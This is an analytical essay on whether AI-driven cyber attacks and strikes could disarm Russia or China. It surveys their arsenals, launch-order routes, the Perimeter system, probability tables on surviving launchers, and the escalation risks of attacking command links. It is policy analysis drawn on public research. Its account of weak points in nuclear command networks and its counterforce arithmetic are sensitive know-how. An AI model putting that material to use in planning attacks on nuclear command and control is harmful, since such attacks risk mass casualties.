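To disarm Russia or China, an attacker would have to stop several kinds of weapon, which sit in different places and get their orders by different routes. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, publishes the best-known public estimates of both arsenals. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads, of which about 1,800 are on missiles or at bomber bases. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (same team, 2026) estimates that China has about 620.

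### What an attacker would have to stop

The tables that accompany the two studies, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, give these figures for the main forces:

| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | 126 | 343 silos, not all loaded |
| Long-range missile launchers on trucks | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 13, with 208 missiles | 6, with 72 missiles |
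| Nuclear-capable bombers | 60 | 20 |

The silo figures are the least certain. *Current status*, a count by a website that tracks Russia's nuclear forces, lists 14 fewer Russian silo missiles but gives the same number of trucks. China began building 320 of its silos in 2020, and the Pentagon thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of them. China also has about 300 truck launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam but not the American mainland. Perhaps a third of those launchers have a nuclear role.

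Silos can't move, and satellites can see them. But Russia keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes, so an attacker would have to block the launch until its own warheads arrived. Truck-mounted missiles are easy to destroy but hard to find once they have left their garrisons. Submarines at sea are even harder to find because seawater blocks radar and nearly all radio, though this also makes it hard for their own commanders to reach them. Bombers are the easiest target because they sit at known airfields, and Russia's don't normally have nuclear weapons on board.

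Russia and China can launch missiles without their warning sensors, but they need the sensors to launch before an attacker's warheads land. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, describes these sensors. Russia has six of a planned ten warning satellites, and its radars cover all approaches. China also has large radars, and the Pentagon counted about five Chinese warning satellites in early 2025.

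China looks much easier to disarm on an ordinary day than in a crisis. It stores nearly all its warheads away from its launchers, and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* estimates that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six of its missile submarines in port or at a shipyard, so an attacker that day would not have had to find any at sea.

Even so, Kristensen and colleagues believe no enemy could prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because it can scatter launchers through tunnels across vast mountain areas. They also think a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to fit warheads to its missiles. That is reasonable, but a government planning a surprise attack would try to avoid raising tension first.

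### How an order to fire gets through

In Russia, only President Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are thought to have the briefcases that can authorise a nuclear launch. According to Kristensen and colleagues, one of the other two must co-sign Putin's order. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities* reports a slightly different procedure, which the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, described at an exercise in October 2025. The president sends a coded order to the defence minister, who adds a code and sends it to Gerasimov. Gerasimov then adds another code and passes the order to the commanders of the services.

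An attacker could block the order by cutting off either man if it has to pass through both, but would have to cut off both if either signature is enough. Russia may also have emergency exceptions that it hasn't made public.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the signal from Russia's warning satellites would also activate Kazbek, the network that connects the leaders' terminals, in a surprise attack. An attacker who suppressed the signal might therefore delay the leaders' response as well as the warning.

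The order then has to reach the weapons. Pimpale lists the main routes, mostly from what is public about the American system, and assumes that Russia's and China's are similar:

| Route | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buried cables | Silos and fixed bases | Satellites can see where crews bury them |
| Communications satellites | Trucks, bases and command posts | There are few of them |
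| High-frequency radio | Units hundreds of miles away | Nuclear explosions disrupt it |
| Very low frequency radio | Submarines near the surface | Large fixed transmitters; backup aircraft have weak signals |
| Extremely low frequency radio | Submarines at depth | Too slow for a launch order, so it only tells the crew to come up |

Russia has at least one more route for launch codes. A unit at Yurya, east of Moscow, operates three Sirena-M missiles that carry no warheads. Kristensen and colleagues describe them as a probable backup for transmitting the codes.

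Parallel links make the attacker's job much harder. Disabling one device was reportedly enough against Iran's air defences in 2025, but a missile silo with four separate links can still fire if any one of them works. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each link, independently of the others, the chance of blocking all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The chance of blocking every link to several such silos would be lower still.

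Pimpale thinks an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines, and could delay orders to trucks by destroying the communications satellites. He expects silos with many buried cables to be much harder to cut off. New software may add weaknesses that these estimates don't account for. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, says there is growing uncertainty about how far states are adding AI to nuclear command.

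### Firing without an order from the top

Cutting every command link may still not prevent retaliation, because nuclear states have planned for the loss of their leaders. The most famous example is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to make sure it could strike back after an attack on Moscow.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter is. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described it as a system "designed to automatically trigger retaliation" in a March 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Pimpale says Perimeter only transferred the decision to officers in a bunker. He cites a retired Soviet general who said planners had considered full automation and rejected it because of the risk of accidental war.

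The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, also describes a human crew. In a passage quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, he gives three conditions for a launch: advance permission from the leadership, seismic evidence of nuclear explosions, and the loss of all communications. The officers could then launch command rockets, which would transmit the firing order to missiles in their silos.

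If Perimeter still works this way, a cyber attack alone would not meet its three conditions, because nothing would have exploded. A cyber attack combined with nuclear strikes would meet two of them, and the leaders could meet the third by giving permission early in a crisis.

Perimeter's current state is unclear. An older ABC News report, *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, says that Russia is believed never to have retired it. The Sirena-M missiles are better evidence, because they seem to do the same job as the command rockets and Russia has recently modernised them. The modernisation suggests that Russia still takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show who can fire the rockets or under what conditions.

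Submarines can carry their orders with them. British missile submarines have a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Neither Russia nor China is publicly known to have an equivalent. Pimpale guesses that other countries' submarines have a similar procedure, but that it would take time to use.

China may well be the exception. Its Central Military Commission has long been reluctant to hand warheads to the armed services, and Kristensen and colleagues presume that it is working on ways to stop a submarine crew from firing without permission. Such controls reduce the danger of an unauthorised launch, but they also mean that an attacker who cut the commission's communications with a submarine might disarm it, at least until someone restored contact.

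### How many launchers would survive

Suppose the enemy has 300 launchers, roughly as many as Russia has land-based long-range missiles, and an attack disables each one independently with probability *p*. On average, 300(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*³⁰⁰.

| Chance of disabling each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
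| 95% | 15 | 0.00002% |
| 99% | 3 | 4.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.983% | 0.05 | 95% |

A 99 percent success rate against each launcher would be an extraordinary technical achievement, but the attack would still fail to disarm the enemy completely 19 times out of 20. If the three surviving launchers held Russian Yars missiles, they could carry about nine warheads in total. To have a 95 percent chance of leaving no survivors, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 5,800 launchers. For comparison, the 2022 attack on Viasat left most of the network's modems working, though the attackers may not have been trying to reach them all.

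These figures also leave out the submarines. One of Russia's newer submarines carries 16 missiles with an estimated four warheads each, so an attack that missed a single boat could leave Russia with 64 warheads.

Suppose instead that all 300 launchers share a flaw, and that attacking it has a 90 percent chance of disabling every launcher and a 10 percent chance of disabling none. The chance of complete success rises from 5 percent to 90 percent, but the average number of survivors also rises, from 3 to 30, because a failed attack leaves all 300 launchers working.

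Nuclear forces do have flaws that many weapons share. In early 2024, American intelligence reportedly found that corruption had left Chinese silos with lids that didn't work well enough for the missiles to launch effectively. That spring, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, one of China's new silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues think workers were probably repairing or replacing the lids. If so, a fault that nobody planted had weakened part of China's deterrent, and China was fixing it within months of the first press reports.

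Having several types of weapon protects a force against such flaws. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* counts six combinations of land missile and launcher, two kinds of submarine missile and two kinds of bomber in Russia's force. If each needed its own attack with a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten attacks worked would be about 35 percent. An attacker may need fewer separate attacks, since the truck and silo versions of the Yars are variants of one missile. A flaw in the system that carries launch orders could affect many types at once, so an attacker would probably gain more from flaws there than from flaws in the missiles themselves.

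An attacker could also combine cyber attacks with bombing. If each stopped 98.7 percent of the launchers, and their failures were unrelated, only about one launcher in 5,900 would escape both, which would meet the 95 percent standard. This is the best mathematical argument for combining them, but their failures would probably be related. For example, keeping a launcher truck in a tunnel for a week with its radio off makes it hard both to find and to hack.

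### Why the attacker couldn't be sure

Besides making an attack reliable enough, the attacker has to verify that it is. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 attack in 100 fails, it needs about 300 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at 299 trials. If one trial fails, the attacker needs about 470 in total.

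Reaching the 99.983 percent standard would take about 17,500 trials with no failures.

Nobody could run so many trials on live nuclear systems. As Winter-Levy points out, a trial on the real network might look like the opening of an attack. If the victim noticed, it might repair the flaw, put its forces on alert, or retaliate. The attacker could try to sabotage the enemy's missile tests, as the United States reportedly did with North Korea, but there are too few tests to provide 300 trials, and repeated failures would prompt an investigation.

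A good simulation could run 17,500 trials very quickly. But any mistake in the simulation would affect every trial, so running more of them wouldn't reveal it. An attack that succeeded in every simulated trial could still fail completely when carried out for real.

Hundreds of trials on the same model of radio or router would be better evidence, but the attacker still wouldn't know whether Russian technicians had changed the settings the month before, or whether the crew had a procedure for carrying on without the device.

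### Would a large AI lead be enough?

In the interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They think cyber attack is the most likely way for AI to threaten nuclear command, but expect it mainly to gain the attacker time. Nuclear networks are among states' best protected, and use a mix of frequencies and software. An attacker would also have to stay inside them for a long time, constantly risking discovery.

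Delay by itself leaves the weapons intact. To exploit the delay, the attacker would have to hit the submarines, trucks and silos almost simultaneously, before any of them fired. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the defender can make this much harder with cheap measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks. The defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to take these measures.

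Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion. It argues that disarming strikes have so far been prevented mostly by their cost, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and building military equipment by a factor of ten for the country in the lead. That country could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, satellites to find trucks carrying missiles, more precise missiles, and thousands of interceptors, while its rival would still be paying the old prices to replace what it lost.

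Cyber and electronic attack play a limited part in this plan. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he thinks AI could find flaws to "confuse, delay, or reduce confidence". A delay of minutes might be enough in an attack on silos. A missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while one launched from the United States would take half an hour to reach its target. Leaders might need fifteen minutes to understand what was happening and decide what to do. Pimpale estimates that killing them would add another ten minutes while authority passed to someone else, but he admits this is a guess.

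In his longer essay he calls slowing the launch a "necessary rather than sufficient condition" for a disarming strike. So he agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani more than their conclusions suggest, since neither side thinks malware and jamming could disarm Russia or China without strikes. They disagree about whether the other conditions for a disarming strike could be met.

Pimpale expects the country with better AI to adapt faster, answering each countermeasure before its rival can invent the next one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the rival to keep up, because it has the easier task and its survival is at stake. Pimpale's own essay supports their view on command links. He writes that cheap construction projects could quickly protect communications with silos, because burying another cable costs much less than destroying it. Ukraine's experience in 2022 is also evidence for their view,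 because its air defences recovered largely by moving and by relying less on links that Russia could jam. Their view may not hold for trucks and submarines, because better sensors could make hiding them steadily more expensive.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also qualify their optimism, because a defender might not have time to react if AI went from ordinary to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. They point out that a country could use AI to learn much more from the intelligence it already collects, without any change that its enemies could see. New satellites and interceptors, by contrast, would be visible and would give a rival years to respond. Pimpale estimates that the whole programme would take two to five years once the lead was large enough.

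Pimpale expected AI to finish software tasks of several days on its own in the early 2030s. The hacking tests of 2026 suggest that this may happen sooner, but factories and rocket launches may not speed up as much. A country with a sudden lead in AI would therefore probably get better cyber weapons well before it had the satellites, drones and interceptors that Pimpale thinks a disarming strike needs.

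Winter-Levy and Pimpale also differ on how complete the strike has to be. Winter-Levy stresses that one missed submarine could ruin the attack, while Pimpale expects missile defence to intercept the missiles that survive. If interceptors stopped nine in ten of those missiles, and each missile carried one warhead, disabling 99 percent of launchers would be as good as disabling 99.9 percent without them. With 99 percent disabled, the interceptors would raise the chance that nothing got through from 5 percent to 74 percent. American defences fall far short of this today. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors that each hit about 55 percent of the time, and decoys would lower that rate.

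Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most of the enemy's weapons are in known locations. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly discuss a crisis, when missile trucks and submarines have dispersed. Pimpale is right that surprise would help enormously, above all against China. But leaders are most likely to consider a first strike in a crisis, when it is least likely to work. Few governments would start a nuclear war in peacetime, and preparing for one would involve months of coordination that a single leak could expose.

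### Acting on less than certainty

All this assumes that a leader would want near-certainty before attacking, but some might not. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about this, according to Winter-Levy. Most academics hold that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons is nearly pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. The other view, called damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

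The dispute matters most when a leader thinks war is coming anyway. Suppose that if the leader waits, the enemy will fire 300 missiles with probability *q*, and that if the leader strikes first, the enemy will fire back an average of three. A leader who cared only about how many missiles the enemy fired would attack once 300*q* exceeded 3, or once the chance of war passed 1 percent. With the common flaw, which leaves 30 survivors on average, the threshold would be 10 percent.

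Few leaders would reason quite like that. Losing the first few cities is probably much worse than losing a few more after a hundred are already lost. If a leader thought that three missiles would be a third as bad as 300, the threshold in the first example would be about 33 percent. The leader would also have to believe the 99 percent figure, which nobody could test, and be willing to kill a great many people on that basis. But 33 percent is still far from certainty, and a frightened government might reach that threshold. The enemy can make the same calculation, and has more reason to fire first if it thinks the leader is close to the threshold.

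The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it. Winter-Levy takes this as evidence that moral and political limits restrain even a country with a huge advantage. It is some evidence, but the United States also had few bombs in those years, and its leaders did not expect an imminent attack.

A state might also hope to use a partial advantage without firing. In the public version of Pimpale's scenario, the leading country shows its rival that the rival would lose a nuclear war, and the rival gives in. Satellites and interceptors would suit this purpose because the rival could see them but would have trouble countering them. Malware would suit it badly because, as with Canopy Wing, an attacker who gave enough detail to be believed would also reveal what the enemy needed to repair.

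Partial disabling would also leave the target able to make serious threats. If Russia lost 95 percent of its 324 land-based missiles, it would still have about 16, as well as its submarines. Winter-Levy argues that the outcome of disputes between nuclear states depends less on who has more weapons than on who cares more and will run a greater risk. His example is North Korea, which the United States and South Korea can't force to give way on the issues it cares about most, even though their combined economy is about a thousand times larger.

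Partial disabling might work better when the attacker demands less. A government that privately doubted its orders would get through might concede an island or a trade dispute, even if it would not surrender its independence. But the attacker would be relying on the target's fear, and a frightened nuclear state could respond in ways other than giving in.

### What failing links could set off

A state that finds its command links failing has reason to disperse its weapons, let lower-ranking officers decide to fire, or fire while it still can. Dispersal sends missile trucks out of their garrisons and submarines to sea, and in China's case puts warheads on missiles. An attack on command links could therefore make the enemy's weapons harder to destroy unless a disarming strike followed immediately.

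Delegating authority makes accidents more likely. Winter-Levy points out that driving the trucks faster and sending fewer radio messages also raise the risk. A local commander with permission to fire has less information than leaders in the capital, particularly when communications are down. The permission may also be hard to withdraw, because the message cancelling it has to travel over the same damaged links.

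Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine says it might use nuclear weapons in response to an enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The clause doesn't mention cyber attacks, but it isn't limited to physical attacks either. Russia benefits from sounding ready to escalate, so the clause is better evidence of what it wants its enemies to fear than of what it would do.

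China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. But Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately that the promise might not hold if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks China could consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command.

Some Chinese units have practised firing before an enemy strike lands. In an exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot. The report didn't specify whether the missiles were nuclear.

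An attacker could cause this kind of alarm without meaning to threaten nuclear weapons. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and at least one brigade reportedly trains for both. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have good reason to disrupt the links to the DF-26s aimed at its base on Guam. Chinese commanders who saw those links fail would have to judge whether the United States was targeting the conventional missiles or the nuclear ones, and they might have to rely on the same damaged links to do so.

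They might also blame an attacker for an ordinary fault. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American early-warning radars, and American leaders briefly mistook the disruption for Soviet jamming. In 1980 a false report of hundreds of incoming missiles came within about a minute of reaching President Carter. These and the other known false alarms of the Cold War ended harmlessly, which suggests that people under this pressure often wait for better evidence. But in those cases people could soon correct the error because their communications still worked, and they might not be able to after a real attack on the command network.

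Governments may react before anyone has such a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risks countries are willing to take in bringing AI into nuclear forces depend on their beliefs about technological progress as well as the progress itself. Pimpale expects states worried about a rival's AI would enlarge their arsenals, shorten decision times and rely more on launching on warning. Each change would make a disarming strike harder and a mistaken launch more likely.

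Even an intruder who only wants to spy can start this process. Spying on a nuclear command network begins with the same hidden access as preparing to disable it, so a technician who finds the intruder's code may be unable to tell which was intended.
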